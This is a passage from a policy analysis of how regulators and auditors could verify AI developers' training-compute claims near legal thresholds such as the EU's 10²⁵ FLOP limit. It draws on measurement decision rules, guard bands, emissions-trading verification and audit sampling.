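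Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Their detector still caught most of these attempts, and the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The slowdown should help the auditor, because slower training uses more chip-hours, so the developer has more to explain.

Neither classifier can identify which model a chip is training. The 1.2 million chip-hours of experiments would look like training because much of that work is training. A power reading can't show which of those experiments count toward the model's total under the Commission's guidelines.

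Scher and Thiergart suggest physically preventing chips from joining a large run instead. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but it couldn't exchange data with the others quickly enough to help train a very large model. This is promising against secret frontier runs, although better methods of distributed training could weaken it. It would do little to prevent small omissions, because one group of 128 chips at the example's training speed could perform 10²³ FLOP in about three weeks.

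### Records that developers cannot edit

Another approach is to have a device make the records automatically, so that they don't depend on what the developer chooses to include. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to sit on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would save a fingerprint of everything that passes through, and an inspector could later pick fingerprints at random and ask the developer for the matching data. This is meant to stop anyone from moving the results of an undeclared run out of the data centre unnoticed.

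The inspector could then use ordinary sampling arithmetic, because the developer would no longer control the population being sampled. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records were false. But that percentage is a share of traffic records, not of compute, and a long training run can produce a fairly small file. The device is still a design and has no measured error rates.

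*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct method, in which secure processors would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result that records how many operations went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up to get the total for the finished model. The total would not depend on developers logging their work correctly or on the auditor estimating utilisation. If it worked, this method would provide the best evidence of any discussed here, but it needs hardware that chips in use today don't have.

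Even then, some compute could go uncounted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers the design in more detail, warns of FLOP "laundering", in which a developer brings in the results of an earlier run disguised as outside data. The new chips would issue accurate receipts for all their own work, but the total would leave out the earlier run.

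## Decision rules for measurements near a legal limit

A developer's compute total is an estimate even when its records are complete. If the best estimate is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could easily be 3% too high or too low, the model may be on either side of the EU threshold. An auditor can explain why a 1% error would matter here, but auditing standards have no rule for what to conclude when nobody can tell whether the error exists.

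Laboratories and inspectors often have to compare an uncertain measurement with a legal limit, for example when they test waste water for mercury. They use a decision rule, which sets out in advance how to treat the uncertainty. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). OIML reprinted it from a joint committee of measurement bodies, whose recent overview still lists it (JCGM, 2023). ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, gives more practical advice.

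### From a reading to a probability

Suppose the police measure a car at 102 km/h where the limit is 100. Radar guns aren't exact, so the true speed may be a little higher or lower. The standard uncertainty, written *u*, describes how far the true speed is likely to be from the reading. It is the standard deviation of the values the true speed could have, given the measurement. OIML gives the example of a radar gun with a *u* of 2% of the reading, or about 2 km/h at this speed.

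If the possible values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the true speed is within one *u* of the reading about 68% of the time and within 2*u* about 95%. Laboratories often report 2*u* and call it the expanded uncertainty.

To work out how likely it is that the car was speeding, the police can divide its distance from the limit by *u*:

*z = (reading − limit) ÷ u = (102 − 100) ÷ 2 = 1*

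For a normal distribution, a *z* of 1 means an 84% chance that the true speed was over 100. A reading of 98 gives a *z* of −1 and a 16% chance, and a reading of exactly 100 gives a 50% chance.

This calculation requires a quantity with essentially one true value, and it assumes that the people measuring it have corrected every bias they know about. Unlike a car's speed at a given moment, a model's compute total can have several values depending on which activities its developer counts, and *u* doesn't cover those differences.

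The calculation also assumes the police knew very little about the car's speed beforehand. Imagine a road where nine cars in ten travel at exactly 99 km/h and the tenth travels at 103. A reading of 101 is equally likely from either kind of car, because it is 2 km/h away from both speeds. The chance that this car was speeding is therefore only 10%, although the formula gives 69%. The example is artificial, but people do aim just below limits, as American banks do with their assets.

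### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The simplest decision rule, which metrologists call simple acceptance, is to compare the reading with the limit and ignore the uncertainty. If the speed limit is 100, the rule treats a car measured at 101 as speeding but not one measured at 99. When a reading is almost exactly on the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. The rule is also called "shared risk" because the driver and the public both bear that risk.

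Simple acceptance works best with a cap on the uncertainty. OIML describes one such rule, in which an inspector compares a measuring instrument's error directly with the maximum permitted error, but the expanded uncertainty of the check can be no more than a third of that maximum.

The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which the decision changes. Its width is usually a multiple of the uncertainty, *k* × *u*, and it can go on either side of the limit.

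Guarded acceptance protects the public by counting measurement uncertainty against the driver. The police would accept a car as lawful only if its measured speed was no more than the limit minus *k* × *u*. With *k* = 2, that is 96 km/h. A car that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of having exceeded 100 km/h, but a driver measured at 98 km/h is treated as speeding despite an 84% chance of having obeyed the law. This rule would be harsh for a speed limit, but it makes more sense for something like a pressurised container that could burst.

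To protect the driver, the police would act only on readings above the limit plus *k* × *u*, or 104 km/h. Under this rule, called guarded rejection, the public bears the risk of measurement error, because some drivers who were speeding will go free.

| Reading | Chance the car was over 100 | Simple acceptance | Guard band protecting the public | Guard band protecting the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
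| 95 km/h | 0.6% | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 98 km/h | 16% | Lawful | Speeding | Lawful |
| 102 km/h | 84% | Speeding | Speeding | Lawful |
| 105 km/h | 99.4% | Speeding | Speeding | Speeding |

The right value of *k* depends on how sure the police want to be. A *k* of 1.64 gives 95% confidence in a decision at the edge of the guard band, 2.33 gives 99%, and 3.09 gives 99.9%. Statistics can't determine which to use, and OIML calls the choice of such limits "business or policy decisions".

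A wider guard band reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The next table shows how often each rule would misclassify two drivers whose true speeds are 99 and 103 km/h.

| Rule | Acts on readings above | Driver at 99 wrongly accused | Driver at 103 wrongly let off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 100 km/h | 31% | 7% |
| Guard band protecting the public | 96 km/h | 93% | Under 0.1% |
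| Guard band protecting the driver | 104 km/h | 0.6% | 69% |

Only a better radar reduces both kinds of mistake. If *u* were 0.5 km/h instead of 2, police using the last rule would act on readings above 101 and would almost never misjudge either driver.

ILAC describes a decision rule with four outcomes instead of two. With the original radar and *k* = 2, a reading below 96 would be a pass, 96 to 100 a conditional pass, 100 to 104 a conditional fail, and anything above 104 a fail. The second edition of a guide from Eurachem, a network of analytical laboratories, also allows conditional or inconclusive results. These labels better reflect the uncertainty of readings near the limit, but they only postpone the decision if a law has just two outcomes. Someone must still decide what happens after a conditional fail, such as a second measurement.

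ILAC expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement. The same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the reading could pick one that gave the result they wanted.

### Speeding tickets, athletes and cattle

Because a speeding ticket can end up in court, OIML calculates the lowest reading that would give police 99.9% confidence that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. The standard uncertainty *u* is 2% of the reading, so the lowest reading is 100 ÷ (1 − 3.09 × 0.02), or about 107 km/h.

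Anti-doping laboratories apply the same principle to substances that athletes are allowed up to a threshold. According to ILAC, a 2014 technical document from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the level for action at the threshold plus 1.645 × *u*, which corresponds to 95% confidence. If the threshold were 100 units and *u* were 10, a laboratory would not report an athlete whose sample measured 110, even though the true level was probably over the threshold.

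A laboratory can also use a guard band to decide which results need further testing. Nandrolone is a steroid that farmers may not use to make animals grow faster, but it occurs naturally in some animals, so there is a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. In OIML's example, a laboratory tests ten prepared samples and gets results with a standard deviation of 0.20. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the laboratory multiplies it by 1.83 instead of 1.64 and adds the product to the threshold. It treats an animal as suspect at 2.37 micrograms per litre or above, and a suspect result leads to a confirmation test.

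A guard band that protects the regulated party gets wider as the measurement gets more uncertain, so a party that takes its own measurements can benefit from using a worse instrument. WADA avoids a version of this problem by using a fixed maximum value for *u*, usually based on results from many laboratories, so an athlete's result doesn't depend on which laboratory tested the sample. A guard band that protects the public creates the opposite incentive, since a company that measures its own pollution can get closer to the limit by buying a better instrument.

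### Auditing tonnes of carbon dioxide

The EU's emissions trading system combines these ideas with an audit. Power stations, factories and airlines must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year and hand over one allowance for each tonne. Most plants calculate the total, mainly from how much fuel they burned and how much carbon dioxide that fuel releases. An independent verifier then checks the report. A developer's compute total is also a physical quantity that the regulated company calculates from its own records.

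The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) covers how plants measure emissions, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) covers how verifiers check those measurements. In the versions dated 1 January 2025, the tolerances depend on a plant's size.

| Category | Average emissions per year | Materiality level | Most uncertainty allowed for the whole plant under the fall-back method |
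|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 tonnes | 5% | 7.5% |
| B | Over 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes | 5% | 5% |
| C | Over 500,000 tonnes | 2% | 2.5% |

The last column applies only to plants that can't reasonably use the standard methods. Normally, the European Commission sets a separate limit for each input. For the amount of ordinary fuel burned, the permitted uncertainty is ±7.5%, ±5%, ±2.5% or ±1.5%, depending on the tier. These are 95% ranges, so ±1.5% corresponds to a *u* of about 0.75%. Plants in categories B and C must normally meet the strictest tier for their main fuels. If that is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive, a category C plant can drop one tier and a category B plant can drop two. The loosest tier, ±7.5%, is a quarter of the 30% margin that the Commission allows for training compute.

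The Commission also sets a monetary value on accuracy for fuel suppliers, which a newer part of the system covers. Suppose a supplier's fuel causes 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year and a better meter would reduce the uncertainty from ±5% to ±2.5%. The improvement is 2.5% of 100,000 tonnes, or 2,500 tonnes. At the Commission's reference price of €60 a tonne, it is worth €150,000 a year, and the supplier can refuse to buy the meter if it would cost more than that.

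The verifier, like a financial auditor, has to reach reasonable assurance that the report contains no material misstatement. But the European Commission excludes the permitted measurement uncertainty from its definition of a misstatement. A gas-fired power station that reports 600,000 tonnes of emissions has a materiality level of 12,000 tonnes. If its meter meets the ±1.5% tier but reads 1% low, the report is 6,000 tonnes too low and contains no misstatement. If an employee leaves 6,000 tonnes out of the spreadsheet, the report is also 6,000 tonnes too low, but it does contain a misstatement. This distinction seems sensible, because the company can correct the spreadsheet but nobody can correct a meter error that is too small to detect.

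A company must correct every misstatement the verifier points out, even one below the 2% or 5% materiality level. If it leaves a small one uncorrected, the national authority must assess it and can replace the company's figure with its own cautious estimate. The verifier can also judge an error below the materiality level to be material because of its nature or circumstances. The definition of a material misstatement includes any error that could affect how the authority treats the report, which would presumably cover an error that moved a plant across a legal boundary.

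### Missing data and second measurements

When a plant's data are missing, the European Commission requires a conservative estimate, one that ensures the company does not understate its emissions. Suppose the power station's gas meter is broken for ten days. On comparable days the station has emitted between 1,500 and 1,800 tonnes, averaging 1,650. The average may be the best estimate, but a conservative one would be closer to 1,800 tonnes a day, and the company would have to surrender up to 1,500 more allowances than with the average.

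This works like a guard band that protects the public. Measurement uncertainty counts against the company, which is also the party that can repair the meter. If the company submits no verified report by the deadline, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the whole year's emissions, so the company shouldn't gain by withholding data.

Verifiers also have a rule for two measurements that disagree. When one plant pipes carbon dioxide to another, both may measure the flow. If the sender measures 10,000 tonnes and the receiver 10,200, the European Commission has the verifier check whether the meters' uncertainty can explain the gap. If it can, both plants report the average, 10,100 tonnes. If it can't, the verifier checks that any adjustment was conservative and that the authority approved it.

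To check that a company's records are complete, verifiers compare them with outside sources where they can. For example, they check an airline's list of flights against air traffic data, including data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

The rules are demanding, but they can't show how often verifiers miss a material error. An independent reviewer who did none of the checking must approve every verification report, and the authority can ask to see the verifier's file. These are good safeguards against sloppy work. To find the failure rate, though, someone would have to measure again at plants that had already passed, using instruments the companies didn't control.

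### A plant just below 500,000 tonnes

Most errors in emissions trading have proportionate consequences. A plant that understates its emissions by 1% hands over 1% too few allowances. But near the boundary between size categories, a small change in the total can change which rules apply. A plant at 498,000 tonnes is in category B, where an error is material above 24,900 tonnes. At 502,000 tonnes, it would be in category C, and the materiality threshold would drop to 10,040 tonnes.

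The European Commission compares a plant's average emissions with the boundary directly, which amounts to simple acceptance. If a plant's average of 498,000 tonnes is uncertain by ±1.5%, there is about a 30% chance that the true average is over 500,000, but the plant is still in category B. Because companies report emissions to the nearest tonne, a plant reporting 500,001 tonnes is in a different category from one reporting 500,000, although the uncertainty at this size could be 7,500 tonnes either way.

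Plants that cross a boundary temporarily have some flexibility. Suppose a power station that usually emits 480,000 tonnes emits 520,000 in an unusually cold year. The authority may let it keep its existing monitoring plan if the company shows that it hasn't exceeded the boundary in the past five years and won't do so again. This exception only covers unusual years, so a company can't use it to argue that its meter may have read too high.

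If a plant has no representative average, for instance because it is new, the company must use a conservative estimate to choose the category. Near a boundary between categories, this will tend to put the plant in the stricter one. The Commission therefore requires the company to allow for uncertainty only when there is no representative average, and ignores the uncertainty of a measured one.

### Does a guard band move the limit?

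A guard band can look like an unauthorised change to the law. Legislators chose 100 km/h, but if the police act only from 107, drivers will learn that they can travel at 103 without penalty, and the limit in practice will be higher than the one on the sign. A guard band on the other side is arguably worse, because it penalises people for readings that the law allows. It may also count the same uncertainty twice, since ILAC notes that some test standards already allow for typical measurement uncertainty in the limit itself.

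The usual reply is that the limit applies to the car's true speed, which nobody can observe, while the guard band applies to the reading. A driver who travels at 103 is still breaking the law, and the police have only decided not to act without stronger evidence. Dropping the guard band would not make the rule neutral, because under simple acceptance the police would wrongly accuse 31% of drivers travelling at 99. Every rule leaves someone bearing the risk of a wrong decision, and simple acceptance assigns that risk according to which side of the limit the reading falls on.

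This reply is right in principle, but the practical problem remains, because drivers respond to the speed at which the police act. How serious the problem is depends mostly on the quality of the measurement. With a *u* of 0.5 km/h, the police could have 99.9% confidence with a guard band of about 1.5 km/h, and few people would complain that this had changed the law. With a *u* of 10 km/h, they would need a guard band of about 31 km/h, and the posted limit would mean very little.

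The objection is stronger when the people enforcing a limit choose the guard band than when legislators publish it with the limit, because the legislators have then openly decided who bears the risk of measurement error. If a law contains only a number, officials still need a decision rule and may adopt one without noticing. For example, an official who only checks whether a reported figure is above or below the number is using simple acceptance.

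## Setting tolerable error for compute claims near a threshold

Regulators use a compute claim mainly to decide whether extra duties apply, and the law sets the threshold for that decision. The size of a material error can therefore be calculated instead of set by convention.

### Headroom as materiality

The error that matters in a compute claim is one large enough to use up the headroom:

*Material understatement = threshold − claimed compute*

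For the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives very different tolerances for different claims.

| Claimed compute | Headroom | Understatement the claim can bear, as a share of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²³ | 1% |

A fixed 5% tolerance would be too loose for the highest claim and twenty times too strict for the lowest. The same percentages apply to claims of 5, 9 and 9.9 × 10²⁵ under the American state laws.

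The headroom must cover the combined errors in a claim, so an auditor would plan the work around a figure smaller than the headroom, as with performance materiality. For a claim of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two omissions of 6 × 10²² FLOP each would be enough to cross the threshold.

An error matters only if the claim is below the threshold and understated, or above it and overstated. For example, a developer that claims 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but used less than 10²⁵ has overstated its compute by at least 9% of the claim and taken on duties it doesn't owe.

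A few other readers need a different tolerance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the limit for modifications at 4 × 10²⁴. If the true total is 1.5 × 10²⁵, the limit is really 5 × 10²⁴. The error makes no difference to the original developer, whose model is over the threshold either way. But a company that used 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a modification would generally count as a provider under the reported total and not under the true one.

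### What sampling can do

Suppose the developer's chips could have performed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the period, and the developer claims 9.9 × 10²⁴ for one model. The other 4.01 × 10²⁵ appears in its records as customer use, experiments, other models and idle time. The auditor wants to know whether any of that compute belongs in the model's total.

The auditor can treat each operation the way monetary-unit sampling treats a dollar. The auditor picks a random point in the chips' activity, finds out which job was running, and checks whether the developer labelled it correctly. The model would be over the threshold if more than 10²³ of the 4.01 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 0.25%, were mislabelled. The clean-sample formula behind the 3/*p* rule then gives the number of draws needed.

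| Claimed compute | Compute outside the declared run | Mislabelled share that would use up the headroom | Clean draws for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 11.1% | 26 |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.4% | 122 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.01 × 10²⁵ | 0.25% | 1,200 |

A sample of 1,200 is large but feasible. If each check took an hour, one person could finish in about 30 working weeks. A large mislabelled job is also easier to find than the table suggests. If the auditor lists the jobs in order and selects points at equal intervals of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a job of 10²³ FLOP will contain about three of those points, so the auditor is certain to check it. The auditor needs the full 1,200 draws to catch an omission spread over many small jobs.

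These sample sizes depend on several assumptions:

- The capacity figure includes all the developer's chips.
- Every operation outside the declared run has the same chance of selection.
- The auditor can always tell whether a job belongs in the model's total.
- The sample contains no errors.
- The developer has counted the declared run exactly.

The method still works if some of these fail, but it needs more draws. If the auditor would recognise only four in five mislabelled jobs, the highest claim needs 1,500 draws instead of 1,200. If the 1,200 draws include one job that belongs entirely to the model, the upper limit on mislabelled compute rises to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the headroom. A plan that allows for one such error needs about 1,900 draws.

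If the fleet of chips has ten times the capacity, the same 10²³ FLOP is a much smaller share of the other work, and the auditor needs about 14,700 draws. Checking a model just below the threshold would therefore take the most draws at the largest developers, which run many jobs at once.

### Errors that sampling cannot remove

The assumption that the developer has counted the declared run exactly is much harder to defend. A 6% gap between formulas, like the one for Llama 3.1 405B, is about six times the headroom of a claim of 9.9 × 10²⁴. That gap would remain even if all 1,200 draws were free of errors.

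Industry guidance accepts errors of about this size. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that approximations be treated as valid if together they change the total by less than 5%. This limit is reasonable for most models, but it is about five times the tolerable error for the highest claim.

Disputes over which compute counts can be larger still. When policymakers adopted compute as a proxy, the main training run made up 90% to 99% of a model's total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning, which regulatory frameworks often leave out. If a developer and a regulator disagree about whether to include a tenth of the compute, an auditor can't settle the question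 by checking every job in the data centre.

Measurement error and mislabelled jobs both use up the same headroom. One cautious approach is to subtract an allowance for measurement error from the headroom and use the remainder as the tolerable error for sampling. The next table does this for a measurement with a standard uncertainty of 3%, setting the allowance at 1.645 times that uncertainty for one-sided 95% confidence.

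| Claimed compute | Headroom | Allowance for measurement error | Headroom left for mislabelled jobs | Clean draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 27 |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 220 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ | None | No sample is large enough |

For the highest claim, the standard uncertainty would have to be below about 0.6% to leave any headroom. A careful operation-by-operation count of a dense model with good logs might achieve this if everyone first agreed on what to count. But Erben and colleagues stress that both standard methods give only approximations, because driver settings, software compilers and chip instruction sets can all affect the count.

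### What the 30% margin leaves open

Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer that reports *R* should have a true total between 0.7*R* and 1.3*R*. That range includes the 10²⁵ threshold when *R* is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, so an estimate in that interval can meet the Commission's standard without showing whether the model is over the threshold.

| Reported compute | True total, if within 30% | Over 10²⁵? |
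|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 6.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.29 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.69 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The top of the unclear range is almost twice the bottom, so even a developer whose training runs grew fourfold in compute each year would take more than five months to pass through it.

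Article 52 of the AI Act has no rule for estimates whose margin of error spans the threshold. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the two-week deadline for notifying as running from when the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the Commission's page on the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, summarises the same two triggers. The first depends on the true total and the second on what the provider knows about it. A provider whose estimate is 9.9 × 10²⁴, give or take 30%, doesn't know whether the requirement is met.

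Section 2.3 of the guidelines bases notification on the estimate alone. A provider with an estimate of 1.01 × 10²⁵ would therefore notify and one with 9.9 × 10²⁴ would not, although the evidence about the two models is nearly the same.

In the same section, the European Commission suggests a broader duty by saying that a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. If the 30% margin were a 95% range, a model with an estimate of 9.9 × 10²⁴ would have about a 47% chance of being over the threshold, which many people would call reasonably likely. But the guidelines never define "reasonably likely", and the instructions that follow are again to compare the estimate with the threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended that regulators set clear standards for when a provider can be reasonably certain of crossing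 the threshold.

### Five ways to handle an uncertain claim

Simple acceptance, which ignores the uncertainty, is easy to apply and predictable, and nobody has to argue about error bars. But if the standard uncertainty is 10%, a model that actually used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP has about a 32% chance of being estimated at or below the threshold. At 3% uncertainty, the chance falls to about 6%. The rule also gives developers no reason to measure well. A developer with two defensible estimates on opposite sides of the threshold can report the lower one.

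A guard band that protects the public would put the limit for estimates below the legal threshold. For a relative standard uncertainty *u* and 95% confidence in one direction, the calculation is:

*Highest acceptable claim = threshold ÷ (1 + 1.645u)*

The regulator would accept claims up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ with *u* at 10%, 9.5 × 10²⁴ at 3%, and 9.8 × 10²⁴ at 1%. Developers would gain from measuring more precisely, but they could also gain by exaggerating their precision. The regulator could prevent this exaggeration by fixing a value of *u* for each estimation method, much as anti-doping authorities do for laboratories.

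The guard band burdens developers who are under the threshold. At 10% uncertainty, a model that actually took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would fail about two times in three. The Commission also couldn't use its guidelines to impose extra duties on such a model, because the guidelines aren't binding and the Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Guard bands are standard practice in measurement, but nobody seems to have published a proposal to use one for training compute.

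The same arithmetic can instead set how accurate an estimate has to be:

*Largest acceptable uncertainty = (threshold ÷ claim − 1) ÷ 1.645*

| Claimed compute | Largest acceptable standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 61% |
| 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8% |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |

A developer at 5 × 10²⁴ could use a rough calculation, while one at 9 × 10²⁴ would need a careful one. The formula is an inference from measurement practice, but its underlying idea has support. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers start with a simple method, then use its result and the relevant threshold to decide whether they need more precision. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish "tolerable error margins", and Erben and colleagues mention an allowed margin of error. None of them ties the margin to how far a developer is below the threshold. An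 accuracy requirement also doesn't settle what to do when a developer can't meet it, as is likely at 9.9 × 10²⁴.

One answer is to require the developer to notify the regulator before anyone decides whether the full duties apply. The developer would hand over its estimate, its uncertainty and the supporting records, and the regulator could ask for a better measurement or look at the model itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends registration requirements because their downside is small, in that some companies will accidentally have to do more paperwork than regulators intended. Heim and Koessler also see notification as a main use of compute thresholds, and would let regulators lift precautionary measures that later prove unnecessary.

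Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify in stages, with a short notice once they have allocated their chips, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. These stages depend on time rather than uncertainty, so using notices for an uncertain range of claims would extend their proposal. Under the Commission's 30% margin, that range would run from 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP up to the 10²⁵ threshold. Making these notices compulsory would probably require a change in the law, but the AI Office already encourages informal contact with providers during training, so it could invite voluntary notices now. It could not postpone a provider's duties for a model that is actually above the threshold, because the Act applies them as soon as the model crosses it.

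The regulator would need staff to read these notices. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Models just below the threshold would add to the work of the 36-person unit that Stan described. The unit might be able to handle short notices if it read them in detail only when something looked odd, but it could not fully investigate every uncertain claim.

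Finally, a regulator could refuse to tolerate any deliberate error, following the SEC staff's view that a small misstatement may be unlawful if managers make it on purpose. Suppose a developer at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP knowingly leaves out 10²² FLOP. The omission is one five-hundredth of the headroom and can't change the model's status, but it would be a good reason to doubt the developer's other figures. This rule is an inference from auditing. The closest existing provision lets the Commission reverse an exemption that a provider persuaded it to grant, if the decision relied on substantially incorrect or misleading information.

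A ban on deliberate errors shouldn't stop developers from making legal choices, such as ending a training run early to stay under the threshold. Choosing the lower of two valid estimates is harder to classify. Developers could avoid the problem by committing to a method before training, or by reporting both estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

The table compares the options for two claims with a standard uncertainty of 3%.

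| Option | Claim of 9 × 10²⁴ | Claim of 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Main weakness | Status for compute claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | No duties | No duties | Ignores uncertainty | The Commission's current approach |
| Guard band protecting the public | No duties | Duties apply | Catches models that are under the threshold | Inference from measurement practice |
| Accuracy that tightens near the threshold | Accurate enough | Not accurate enough | Leaves some claims undecided | Published as a general idea; the formula is an inference |
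| Notification, with duties decided later | No notice needed | Developer notifies | More work for the regulator | Published for models over the threshold; the extension to uncertain claims is an inference |
| No tolerance for deliberate errors | Breach if deliberate | Breach if deliberate | Intent is hard to prove | Inference from auditing |

A combination looks better than any one of them. A developer would start with a rough estimate and refine it only if the uncertainty was too large for its headroom. At 5 × 10²⁴, a page of arithmetic would be enough. At 9 × 10²⁴, an estimate with 10% uncertainty would fail, but one with 3% would pass. At 9.9 × 10²⁴, the developer would probably have to notify the regulator. The ban on deliberate errors would apply at all three levels.

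### Is a rough proxy worth measuring precisely?

Some critics would consider this effort misplaced because compute is a poor guide to risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a larger or smaller number. Smaller models often outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Compute thresholds also apply equally to two models with the same training compute, even when only one has had safety training.

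Hooker accepts fixed limits for things like driving speed and blood alcohol, where the underlying pattern is stable. The relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly for a fixed threshold, so Hooker would adjust the threshold each year to the models released and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

Techniques that developers apply after training weaken the proxy further. Hooker cites an estimate that some of them improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it if users run it with enough computation, though performance may level off without further research. Counting that computation toward the threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how people used the model. *Hardware-Level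 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats Hooker's objection as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules that rely on compute. It adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run.

Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker point by point in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They accept that better algorithms let smaller models catch up, but argue that the threshold doesn't have to cover every dangerous model because the Commission can designate small ones separately. They would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would have experts review it continually. They also agree that the existing thresholds lack a clear scientific justification, and recommend raising the EU figure to 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker raises relevant challenges but pays too little attention to what thresholds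 are for.

This reply is convincing for a first filter, but it doesn't show that a model at 1.01 × 10²⁵ is more dangerous than one at 9.9 × 10²⁴. The case for measuring carefully near the threshold is legal. Two developers with the same true total should have the same duties, and neither should escape them by counting badly. Still, Hooker's critique is a good reason not to spend too much on the last 1%. If the number is only a rough guide to risk, asking the developer for a notice makes more sense than paying for 1,200 checks and a perfect measurement.

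Moving the threshold wouldn't solve the measurement problem either. With a threshold of 10²⁶ and the same 30% margin, the unclear range would run from 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.43 × 10²⁶.

### Developers aiming for the tolerance

Publishing a tolerance may in effect raise the threshold. American managers treated the auditors' 5% convention as an allowance in the 1990s, and developers could do the same with the Commission's 30%. A developer that trained a model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 10²⁵, which is within 30% of the actual figure and not "greater than" the threshold. The guidelines don't permit this, since the reported figure must reflect the developer's best judgement. But a regulator would struggle to prove that the developer had a more accurate estimate and withheld it.

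A guard band below the threshold is less open to this abuse. Its drawback is that if the regulator accepts claims up to 8.6 × 10²⁴, developers will aim for 8.5 × 10²⁴, and the limit in practice will be lower than the one in the Act. However, an ordinary counting error at 8.5 × 10²⁴ would probably still leave the true total below 10²⁵, which is the band's purpose. The band would offer little protection against a developer that deliberately omitted a large part of its training.

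Notification changes the incentive less, because a developer gains little by avoiding a short form. Some developers might still stay just below 7.7 × 10²⁴ to keep the regulator away, and a cluster of claims there would be worth investigating. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that definitions can lead developers to design training methods that comply on paper but avoid the purpose of the rule.

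### Costs for smaller developers

Precise measurement takes staff, logs and sometimes outside help, so a strict tolerance could favour large companies. Under the guard band, a developer with 3% uncertainty could use about 11% more compute than one with 10% uncertainty before its claim failed. A smaller company with the higher uncertainty would have to train a weaker model, pay for better measurement or accept duties it may not owe.

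Companies near the EU threshold need not be very large. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million and that computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. On that trend, the same training would cost about $4 million two years later. As costs fall, Heim and Koessler expect more companies with fewer resources to reach a fixed threshold. The problem is smaller under the American state laws, where the heaviest duties also depend on revenue.

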